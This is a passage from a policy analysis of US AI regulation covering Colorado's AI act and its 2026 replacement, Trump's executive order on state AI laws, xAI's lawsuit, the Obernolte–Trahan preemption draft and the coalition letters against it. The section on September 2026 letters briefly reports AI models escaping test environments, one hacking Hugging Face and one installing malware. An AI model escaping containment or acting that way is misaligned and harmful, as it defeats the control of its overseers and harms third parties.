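Business groups opposed the bill from the start. Modugno (2024) testified against it for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, which represents over 1,000 businesses. While telling California legislators that SB 1047 dealt with imagined threats, the Chamber of Progress (2024) called the Colorado bill's sponsor "justly concerned with civil rights abuses." But it objected that people can't always tell where an AI system's discriminatory result came from or who is responsible for it. This is a real difficulty because if an employer adjusts purchased software using its own hiring records, either the employer or the vendor could be at fault for a biased result.

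Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill "with reservations". In his signing statement, he warned of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Colorado Politics (2025) reported that he asked the sponsors to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that his opposition to a patchwork led him to support the ten-year federal moratorium in 2025. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of the 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium.

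Weiser had doubts about the act too. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he told a state Senate committee that the amendments it was considering would not fix the act's "unintended and problematic consequences". He recommended a delay if legislators could not do better. Four other prominent Colorado Democrats, including Senator Michael Bennet and the mayor of Denver, pressed for a delay, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026).

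The act's defenders thought it was too weak. Consumer Reports, which had backed the bill in 2024, objected that companies could hide evidence of discrimination by calling it a trade secret. EFF criticised the presumption that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the act's procedures, because this could make it harder for victims to prove their claims. The Public Interest Coalition, an alliance of 13 groups, asked the state's task force on the act to recommend banning the sale and use of discriminatory decision software.

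### A special session in August 2025

The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, and Polis called a special legislative session in August 2025 partly to change it before then. TechFreedom (2025), a technology-policy think tank, joined others in asking for a pause until August 2027. They argued that companies operating across state lines would have to follow Colorado's rules in other states too.

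Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who had written the act, proposed replacing it with a shorter AI Sunshine Act. Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor groups back plan to replace Colorado AI law* describes his proposal as a significant retrenchment, but a broad coalition of consumer, labour and civil-rights groups supported it. Under the bill, people would have learned when software influenced important decisions about them and could have corrected the data. Developers would have had to warn their customers about the risk of breaking civil-rights laws. ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* calls these "bare minimum protections". Legislators could not agree on any rewrite, so they postponed the original act to 30 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025) reported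 that Polis signed the delay on 28 August.

Polis then convened a new working group of companies, hospitals, school districts and consumer advocates to negotiate another version. So more than three months before Trump intervened, some of the act's defenders had accepted a much weaker law and the governor was looking for one.

### Trump's executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, soon after Republican leaders left preemption out of the defence bill. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the order, singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying it may "force AI models to produce false results".

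A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, points out that this order does not preempt anything automatically. Trump instead gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
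- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of state laws that the administration considers onerous. States with laws on the list would lose leftover federal broadband money that they don't need for building networks. Senator Ted Cruz had tried a broadband condition for the moratorium in June.
- Federal agencies would consider reserving other grants for states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while they receive the grant.

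Trump also instructed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state rules. That standard mainly threatens frontier AI laws such as SB 53, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. In line with his complaint about Colorado's law, Trump instructed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

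### The draft attacked both camps' laws

A draft of the order that circulated in November treated the two camps as one opponent. The LessWrong post *Rumored Trump EO* gives the text. The poster transcribed it with ChatGPT and warned of possible errors, but Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* confirms that the draft's main targets were California's and Colorado's laws. The draft said California's frontier law rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It blamed the state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who frighten legislators into passing rules that favour the regulated companies.

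That accusation fits Colorado badly, because the act's known supporters were mostly consumer, labour and civil-rights groups that wanted stricter duties on companies. The White House dropped both the accusation and the attack on California from the final order, for reasons that are unclear. Frontier laws were still at risk because the commerce secretary could put them on the list, but Colorado's discrimination law was the only example left in the order of what states had done wrong.

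### Which state laws the White House would spare

The final order also has exemptions that the draft lacked. Trump asked two advisers to write a proposal for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. They could also exempt "other topics as shall be determined".

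A federal law with these exemptions would affect members of the coalition differently. Parents' groups and social conservatives could keep the state laws they care about most. AI ethics groups could keep limits on state agencies' use of AI, such as rules on software that decides who gets benefits, but would lose laws on biased software used by private employers and lenders. The exemptions do not cover frontier laws, though the White House could add them later if it wanted the safety groups' cooperation. It is much less likely to add discrimination laws, because Trump cited one to justify preemption.

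Like Cruz and Blackburn's deal on the moratorium, the exemption for child safety makes it easier for conservatives to leave the coalition. Many of them reject disparate-impact liability, so they would have little reason to defend Colorado's act once their own laws were safe.

But children's groups have reasons not to rely on the exemption. It applies only to the proposal for Congress, and the litigation task force and funding conditions have no exemptions. In February 2026 the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, half of which was about protecting children. That summer the Justice Department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in challenging Minnesota's ban on "nudify" software, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was still considering whether to suspend the ban.

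The White House published its recommendations for Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. One is that national-security agencies should be able to understand what frontier models can do and make plans to mitigate any dangers. Safety groups want the government to have that expertise, but the recommendation does not call for the public safety plans and incident reports that state frontier laws require.

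### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the Colorado act. The company argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's view of fairness. It also argued that the act regulated business far outside the state, because it applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. According to Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*, its lawyers claimed that the act "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate". They argued that the act required companies to guard against unintended discriminatory effects but still let them use AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and that this double standard violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee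 of equal protection. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's civil-rights division, claimed that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*.

Preventing discrimination can make software more or less accurate, depending on how a company does it. Suppose hiring software marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and where they live has little to do with how well they work. Removing that factor makes the scores both fairer and more accurate. But if two groups differ on average in what the software predicts, forcing equal results may reduce accuracy. The act required only reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, not equal results, so Trump's claim about false results applies to one possible way of complying with it. xAI's free speech argument also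 applies poorly to much of what Grok does, because the act covered software used in consequential decisions, not ordinary conversation.

No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April, the judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser to pause the case. Under the agreement, Weiser cannot pursue violations of the act, or of any law that replaced it in that legislative session, that occur before the court rules on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling.

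### The replacement law

Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. Rodriguez was again a sponsor, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and both chambers passed the bill by large majorities. The bill kept notices and dropped the duty to check for discrimination, as did the reduced AB 1018 in California that August.

| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
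|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | yes | no |
| Yearly impact assessments | yes | no |
| Reports to the attorney general about discrimination | within 90 days | no |
| Notice before using the software | yes | yes, and a prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | yes | yes, within 30 days |
| Human review of an adverse decision | where technically feasible | where commercially reasonable |

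People harmed by biased software can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law. The new act confirms this and divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, which partly answers the Chamber of Progress's complaint that responsibility was unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that the act voids contracts that shift liability for discrimination to the other party. But the act largely exempts health-care providers and gives companies 60 days to correct most violations before the attorney general can sue.

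The new law's main duties do not apply until January 2027. In late October 2026, Weiser's office was still taking comments on its rules, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). xAI can ask for an injunction until 28 days after Weiser adopts the final rules, so enforcement could begin well after January.

Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the rewrite to both industry pressure and xAI's lawsuit. The order and the lawsuit probably made legislators more willing to compromise, but Polis, Weiser and Colorado businesses had wanted changes long before either. The rewrite has not ended the federal dispute. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt even the reduced act.

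### What civil-rights groups would lose to preemption

The civil-rights groups argue for state laws mainly on the grounds that companies use AI secretly. In a December 2024 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), 13 labour, consumer, civil-rights and privacy groups wrote that companies use AI to make decisions that alter people's lives and careers, "often without their knowledge", and that many of these systems are known to be biased. A 2025 briefing for legislators, described in Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law*, gives examples of software that collects data from social media profiles, analyses facial expressions and produces risk scores. Workers and consumers often have no way to challenge the results.

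Discrimination in hiring and lending was illegal long before AI laws existed, but it is hard to detect, a problem that also came up in the debate over AB 1018. Preemption would leave people with the right to sue over discrimination but remove the notices and tests that help uncover it. Federal agencies are also unlikely to look for it themselves, because Trump has told them to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

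The groups also want states to be free to go further than Colorado did. EFF urged other states to pass their own laws, and the December letter called for stronger protections that built on existing civil-rights law. A federal ceiling would also rule these out. But Colorado's own legislature dropped the state's testing rules, so defeating preemption would not by itself bring them back.

### Who defended the act

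Consumer Reports wrote the 2025 briefing with the Colorado AFL-CIO (the state's union federation), the Center for Democracy and Technology, the ACLU of Colorado and the legal group Towards Justice. During the special session, EPIC (2025) asked legislators to keep the act's protections. TechEquity Action's *A Call to Strengthen Colorado’s AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025), a letter to Polis, described older people's fears that insurers' algorithms would deny them care. TechEquity was also supporting SB 53 in California that month.

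None of these organisations is an AI safety group, nor is any of the 13 that signed the December letter. Their letters and briefings do not cover everyone who lobbied in Denver, so a safety group may have defended the act in some other way. The lawsuit is even weaker evidence, because the judge paused it before outside groups had much chance to file arguments.

A few safety groups defended the act indirectly by signing Demand Progress's letters to Congress in 2025, but this took little sacrifice, since the ban the letters opposed would also have blocked frontier laws. In Colorado, the threat to the act came largely from local politicians and businesses, who did not threaten frontier laws, so support from safety groups there would have been the strongest evidence of their commitment to the ethics camp's aims.

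It is also unclear whether any commentator close to the safety camp openly proposed giving up discrimination laws to save state frontier laws. Anton Leicht's proposed bargain over preemption came close, since it would have included giving up laws like Colorado's.

### Results on the five tests

- *Breadth:* partly passed. Unions, consumer organisations, privacy groups and a linking group joined civil-rights groups in defending the act, but no AI safety group is known to have done so.
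- *Reciprocity:* not shown on the safety side. The letters to Congress protected all state AI laws at once, and there is no known case of a safety group defending Colorado's act in particular. TechEquity supported both camps' laws.
- *Cost:* open. The order's exemptions offer children's groups a reason to abandon the ethics camp, but Trump did not promise to spare frontier laws, so the safety groups had no such offer to refuse.
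- *Shared content:* failed. Neither version of Colorado's law deals with catastrophic risk, and the impact assessments, which resemble the risk assessments in frontier laws, disappeared in 2026.
- *Persistence:* not shown. Several of the act's defenders campaigned for it from 2024 onwards, but they seem to have done so without the safety groups, even when the threat came from within Colorado.

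## The federal preemption bill of 2026 and the letters against it

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, and would put federal safety duties on the largest developers instead. The 2025 moratorium had offered AI safety groups nothing in exchange for preemption, so the draft was the first real test of whether they would accept such a trade. The most prominent of them refused, as did unions, consumer groups and parents' organisations. In September many of the same organisations wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. Civil-rights groups had written to the same leaders two days earlier about AI and discrimination in lending, and only one organisation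 signed both letters.

### What the draft would require

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two more Democrats and two Republicans joined them in releasing the 269-page text (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The frontier rules come first, but much of the draft deals with the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

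Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, carry over the main duties of California's SB 53, including the published safety plan. They keep its thresholds, its deadlines for reporting incidents and, almost word for word, its definition of catastrophic risk. The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI. (The bill sends the urgent 24-hour report to law enforcement, while the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sends it to CAISI.)

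The draft is stricter than SB 53 in several places. A company would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and sue developers. The draft would also protect contractors who report violations of federal AI law from retaliation, a protection that California's legislature cut from SB 53.

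The biggest addition is a requirement that each large developer hire an auditor twice a year, one licensed by CAISI and independent of the AI industry. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. Under the draft, the auditor would also judge whether the plan was good enough, so a company could no longer comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

However, the standard for adequate precautions is loose. A company's precautions would pass if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could argue that this justified a considerable chance of disaster. Auditors could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for a lenient auditor would be losing its licence.

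The audit section doesn't ban companies from releasing a model that fails, although CAISI could write rules that require some corrections. New York's original RAISE Act contained such a ban. The draft also exempts the audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public would not see them.

### Which state laws would survive

The one-sentence preemption clause bars states and cities from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before making a model available, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe to release. The clause covers every AI model, so it would apply to a small model that scores rental applicants as well as to ChatGPT.

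Three exceptions would considerably narrow the bill's preemption of state laws. States could keep generally applicable laws, such as ordinary civil-rights law, and people could still sue under common law. States could also regulate anything that happens after a model becomes available, including how companies sell it and how employers or landlords use it.

The table applies these rules to the main laws and bills discussed so far. Courts might draw some of the lines differently.

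| State law or bill | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | overrides duties to plan and test before release; duties to report later incidents might survive |
| Bias tests by developers before sale, as in the 2025 version of California's AB 1018 | bars states from requiring them |
| Colorado's 2026 law on notices and explanations | spares it |
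| Illinois's law on AI in hiring | spares it |
| California's "No Robo Bosses Act" | spares it |
| California's Adam's Law on companion chatbots | spares most of it; the risk assessment before release is open to dispute |

The draft would therefore mostly override the safety camp's work, replacing it with federal duties. The ethics camp would keep nearly every law it had won. It would lose the chance to make developers check for bias before they sell their software, a requirement it had sought without success in California and Colorado. That loss is serious, but much smaller than what the moratorium would have caused.

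The exchange is worse for the safety camp than it first appears, because preemption would start before the federal duties. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire their first auditors. During that year, a company could be free of California's duty to publish a safety plan without yet having to publish one for the federal government. Preemption, the federal plans and the audits would all lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. States would therefore give up three years of frontier rules for as little as two years of federal ones, and the draft would not stop a later Congress from renewing the preemption without the duties.

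### The campaign started before the text came out

Trahan had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, so the groups that had worked with her saw her talks with Obernolte as the start of a betrayal. On 21 May, two weeks before the draft appeared, 47 organisations wrote to her, asking her to reject "any deal that would preempt state AI laws" (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). Two of the 47, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on AI safety. The others include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of People with Disabilities, Greenpeace USA, many parents' groups and TechTonic Justice, which works on how AI affects poor people.

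The signatories warned Trahan that preemption could override a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge pornography and state codes that make online services safer for children. The draft would have spared the Massachusetts law, which is about what people do with AI tools, and probably most of the children's codes. The signatories couldn't have known this in May, but their opposition didn't depend on the details. They offered to help Trahan write a federal baseline only if it preempted no state laws.

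Around the same time, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode, Demand Progress, Public Citizen, the youth group Design It For Us and a local chapter of Indivisible launched a petition in Massachusetts. It had over 3,800 signatures when MacKenzie announced it in *Voters Warn Trahan*. Tech Oversight surveyed voters in both sponsors' districts that month.

ARI then bought ads in Trahan's district. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* says they were about the risks of AI to children and to civil rights. ARI announced them on a Monday, apparently three days before the draft came out. *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a scathing column in the Massachusetts politics newsletter MASSterList, describes two ads and a six-figure budget. The first ad shows footage of 1960s civil-rights marches, then a headline about AI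 discriminating against people at work. It then accuses Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs" who want to roll back civil rights. The second sets alarming headlines to "Amazing Grace". The commentator Leicht adds that one of the ads ends with a vigil for dead children, and that neither discusses whether the draft would make frontier AI safer.

No group close to the safety camp is known to have spent more on a message about discrimination than ARI did on these advertisements. They are weak evidence that ARI had adopted the ethics camp's aims, however, because the message fits the draft poorly. The draft would have left in place laws against discrimination at work, including both ordinary civil-rights laws and rules on how employers use AI. The civil-rights spot is a good example of the rhetorical cover that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had warned about. ARI may have sincerely feared that courts would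 read the clause more broadly, but a Massachusetts voter would not have learned this from the thirty-second spot, which showed marchers and antisemitic chatbots.

### What the groups said against the draft

The Tech Oversight Project's (2026) main complaint, in a statement on the day of the draft's release, was that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The statement also said the draft gave away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return", which is hard to defend because the draft offers twice-yearly audits. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) more accurately calls the federal system weak and convoluted.

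*Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter that Demand Progress organised on 18 June, concedes more. Over 130 organisations signed it, including SEIU, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Young People's Alliance. They acknowledged that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions", among them transparency from the largest developers, but thought Congress could pass these on their own merits, without preemption. They therefore rejected any deal that would trade preemption for such provisions.

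Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) also argued that the states had not created the confusing patchwork that companies complain about, because the few laws that had passed were deliberately similar. It added that Congress would be freezing these laws just as the technology was moving fastest. The claim of similarity describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois much better than it describes state laws on discrimination, which differ a good deal. A coalition made up largely of unions and consumer groups was therefore defending the safety camp's state laws.

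The harms named, however, were still mostly chatbots that flirt with children, deepfake pornography, and automated decisions about health and jobs. Under the bill, states could have kept regulating nearly all of these. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins 130+ Groups Opposing Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2026) lists both discrimination and cybersecurity among the risks, much as the 2025 letters did.

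The letter had about half as many signatories as the one Demand Progress organised during the 2025 fight over the defence bill. Perhaps the narrower clause worried fewer organisations, but it is just as likely that many saw less urgency in responding to a discussion draft.

In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also defended the states' role. It praised state lawmakers for protecting families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled, and called restricting them "a generational mistake". That argument applies to both frontier AI laws and discrimination laws.

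On 16 June more than 200 state lawmakers wrote to Congress. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), mentions children, workers, artists, families and consumers. *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* also includes a statement that gives what may be the best reason for the ethics camp to worry. It predicts that technology companies will use the clause in court against state laws that its drafters never meant to override. This is a real danger, because a landlord's software supplier, for instance, could argue that a duty to report the accuracy of its scores regulates how it trains the model. A state might win that case after two years of litigation, but most of the three years would be over by then.

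The draft also had critics outside the alliance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet of significant federal action but reported opposition from industry as well as from civil society and labour. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI found the draft inadequate to the problem. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

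### Leicht's case for a trade

Leicht had argued for a trade before the draft existed, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. Leicht expects the safety camp's influence to shrink soon. Voters are becoming more worried about AI, but mainly about jobs and children, so politicians will respond with laws on those issues, most of which will do nothing about catastrophic risk. Leicht therefore thinks safety groups are mistaken to count on public anger to advance their ideas.

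Leicht doubts that safety groups' partners will help them win a rule on frontier AI. Child-safety groups and unions readily opposed the 2025 moratorium because it threatened the laws each group cared about most. But Leicht sees no good reason for a union to support a frontier rule when it could ask for a law on jobs instead. If safety groups attached a frontier rule to a partner's bill, it would be the easiest part to cut when votes were tight, and he sees little sign that the partners would risk their bill to save it. Industry's political money would make this worse, since lobbyists could attack the frontier clauses and leave the popular ones alone. In time, the partners might stop inviting safety groups to their meetings.

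Leicht therefore wanted safety groups to make their deal with the technology optimists while both still had some power. Under it, preemption would reach beyond frontier AI, and the safety groups would keep the ethics camp's demands out of the bill. He expected the safety groups' partners to resent this. He advised negotiating privately, and suggested that groups with close ties to the coalition could voice mild objections in public while letting lawmakers know they would not fight the deal.

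The Obernolte–Trahan draft was, by his standards, better than the bargain he had asked for. He had thought that copying SB 53 into federal law would be too little to tempt safety groups, and the draft goes well beyond SB 53. He had expected to accept broad preemption in exchange, but the draft preempts only laws on development. He liked the draft and was dismayed when safety groups did not.

In his later essay, Leicht gives two explanations for the refusal. First, the safety groups were bound to the alliance they had built against the moratorium. That alliance runs from progressive Democrats to right-wing populists, and most of its members would never accept preemption in exchange for frontier safety. Second, the safety groups wanted to defeat an early deal because they believed that more state laws and more public concern would get them better terms later. He considers both choices reasonable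 but damaging, because a politician who cares about frontier safety and disagrees with the unions may conclude that any independent proposal will bring attack advertisements.

The June letter supports his claim about the partners, who called some of the draft's provisions worth having but still would not trade for them. His claim that they have no reason to support frontier rules is weaker, because SEIU and California's labour federation had supported SB 53 even though it offered their members very little.

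### Loyalty, bargaining or a poor offer

The draft was the first chance to apply the cost test to the safety camp. Leicht's two explanations imply opposite results.

If he is right that the safety groups were bound to their partners, they refused out of loyalty and gave up a lot by doing so. They gave up compulsory audits of every leading developer, including a judgement on whether each safety plan was adequate. No state had such audits. They also gave up $100 million a year for CAISI and protection for contractors who report violations. Groups that are only bargaining usually wait for an offer, but Encode and the Future of Life Institute had promised in May to oppose any preemption, before they knew what Obernolte and Trahan would propose.

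If he is right that the groups believed they could get better terms, they expected to get later whatever they gave up. A bargainer can also announce a red line early to win larger concessions. One sentence in the June letter suggests that at least some of the partners would accept preemption on some terms too. In the passage quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026), the signers ask for a federal floor and then begin a condition with "Until Congress is ready to offer far stronger protections than the state laws". People who reject preemption on principle would have no reason to include such a condition.

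A simpler explanation than either of Leicht's is that even a safety group with no partners might have turned the draft down. It would have lost three state frontier laws at once, waited up to a year for the federal plans and audits, and seen the arrangement expire two years after that. The federal officials enforcing it would have worked for an administration that had called Utah's frontier bill unfixable. Leicht himself thinks the draft was never likely to pass, so the safety groups lost little by opposing it except the goodwill of its sponsors.

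The draft's terms also make it hard to tell whether safety groups opposed it out of loyalty to ethics groups. A bill that kept frontier rules and cancelled discrimination laws would have tested that loyalty more clearly. This draft did nearly the reverse, overriding frontier laws and sparing most laws on how people use AI, so safety groups that opposed it were mainly protecting their own state laws. Their opposition also helped preserve the option of requiring bias tests before sale, which the ethics camp wanted, but no safety group gave that as a reason in the statements quoted here.

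The refusal is modest evidence of loyalty to coalition partners. ARI and Encode had joined a petition drive with Demand Progress and Public Citizen, and accepting the draft would have meant abandoning that campaign partway through, so their ties to the coalition were clearly a consideration. But no safety group is on record as saying that the frontier terms were good enough and refusing them anyway for its partners' sake.

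### Two letters to the Senate in September

That summer, AI agents escaped from test environments at several companies. In July an OpenAI model broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI did not notice for about a week. By September the Senate was working on its own AI framework, and two groups of organisations wrote to Senate leaders within two days of each other.

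Twenty organisations signed the letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). At least seven are in or close to the safety camp: the Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Most of the others work on consumer protection, democratic reform or tech accountability, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress Action and the Tech Oversight Project. Common Sense Media and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and four researchers signed as individuals. One of the researchers, Malo Bourgon, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

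All of them signed the statement that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A very similar sentence had caused a public quarrel in 2023. The joint letters of 2025 had mentioned catastrophe only in passing, if at all, and few safety groups had signed them. Catastrophe was the subject of this letter, and about a third of the signatories came from the safety camp.

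The signatories made three demands. The government should set binding safety standards for advanced AI instead of leaving companies to write their own. Independent audits of models and their development should be mandatory. Federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules. The first demand goes further than the June draft, under which companies would still have written their own safety plans, subject to federal regulations and audits. The third rules out the draft's central trade, which was federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. The signatories also named whistleblowers and children's chatbots, but not discrimination, as matters for Congress.

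This counts against part of Leicht's argument. He was convinced that neither alarming incidents nor a broader movement would get frontier rules passed, and that groups with other priorities had little reason to support such rules. After a summer of alarming incidents, Common Cause and Consumer Reports were asking for them. But the groups risked nothing by signing, so the letter does not resolve Leicht's main doubt, which was whether they would ever give something up for frontier safety.

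It also supports his view that safety groups were waiting for better terms. Three months after rejecting the June draft, they were asking for more than it had offered, with support from a broader set of consumer and democracy groups. Whether they were right to wait depends on whether Congress passes something stronger.

On 14 September nine civil-rights, housing and consumer organisations had written to object to a much narrower measure, section 10509 of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill. They included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Legal Defense Fund, UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The section would let financial firms test AI products while exempt from some of the laws that normally apply. The organisations feared that a lender could escape punishment for rejecting black applicants whose credit was as good as that of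 white applicants, or get permission not to collect the data on race that would reveal this.

Common Cause, which campaigns for voting rights and honest government, is the only organisation on both lists, but absence from either list is not a sign of hostility. A group such as FAR.AI, which does technical research on AI safety, has no special expertise in mortgages, so the organisers of a letter on fair lending had no reason to ask it to sign. Civil-rights groups could likewise leave a letter on binding standards for frontier models to others.

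The text of the letters is better evidence of cooperation than the lists of signatories. Near the end of their letter, the civil-rights groups cite the Hugging Face attack, a case in which an Anthropic model escaped a British government test and installed malware, and similar incidents with models from Meta. They conclude that the rules on testing should not be loosened now. The argument confuses two meanings of "test". A model breaking out of a sealed computer is a very different problem from a bank getting a temporary exemption from lending law, and tighter security on the computer would not help the bank's borrowers. Even so, the Leadership Conference and the Legal Defense Fund were treating loss of control over AI as a fact that mattered to their own cause, three years after prominent AI ethics advocates had dismissed warnings about it as hype.

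The organisations that signed the 16 September letter did not reciprocate by including discrimination, although they proposed a general framework for federal AI law and mentioned chatbots and whistleblowers. Even a short clause on discrimination might have lost them some conservative support. The Institute for Family Studies had also signed letters in 2025 that left discrimination out, and the organisers may have omitted it again to keep such partners. Consumer Reports, which had defended Colorado's discrimination law, signed the letter despite the omission.

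### The attorneys general ask for federal rules

On 24 September a group of state attorneys general asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" for AI. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counts 23 states in its headline but lists 24, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Fewer attorneys general signed than had asked Congress in 2025 not to preempt state AI laws, but they asked for more, including federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace the development of AI.

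The attorneys general, who also enforce civil-rights and consumer law, made the safety camp's demands. The states represented included California, Illinois and Colorado, where Phil Weiser is attorney general. The attorneys general cited the Hugging Face attack and warned of threats to the financial system, infrastructure and national security. They also asked Congress not to preempt state laws (Steele, 2026), which put them on the same side as the organisations that had written eight days earlier.

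By then the argument in Washington had shifted since 2025. The attorneys general and both camps' allies now wanted Congress to act, and the dispute was over whether federal rules should replace state rules or set a minimum that states could exceed. The Senate was still working on a framework. Republican leaders, who had tried to use the annual defence bill for preemption the previous November, can try again every autumn.

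### Results on the five tests

- *Breadth:* passed. Over 130 organisations opposed the June draft, and the September letter on frontier AI brought consumer groups, democracy campaigners and a conservative think tank together with the main safety groups. No organisation whose main subject is racial discrimination signed the September letter.
- *Reciprocity:* partly passed, again mostly by one side. Demand Progress's coalition defended state frontier laws, and civil-rights groups cited escaped AI models in a letter about lending. ARI paid for advertisements about discrimination, but they described the draft badly, and the safety groups left discrimination out of their demands to the Senate.
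- *Cost:* partly passed. This was the first real offer to the safety camp, and leading safety groups refused it. They may have done so out of loyalty, in the hope of better terms or because the offer was poor, and the draft would have hurt their own state laws more than their partners'.
- *Shared content:* failed. The June draft has enforceable duties on catastrophic risk. For workers, it would make employers say when AI had contributed to a mass layoff, but it has no rule against algorithmic discrimination. The September letter doesn't ask for one.
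- *Persistence:* partly passed. ARI, Encode, Demand Progress and Public Citizen were still working together more than a year after the moratorium failed, and by September they were asking for a law as well as opposing one. But the threat of preemption had not gone away, so they had not yet had to cooperate without it.
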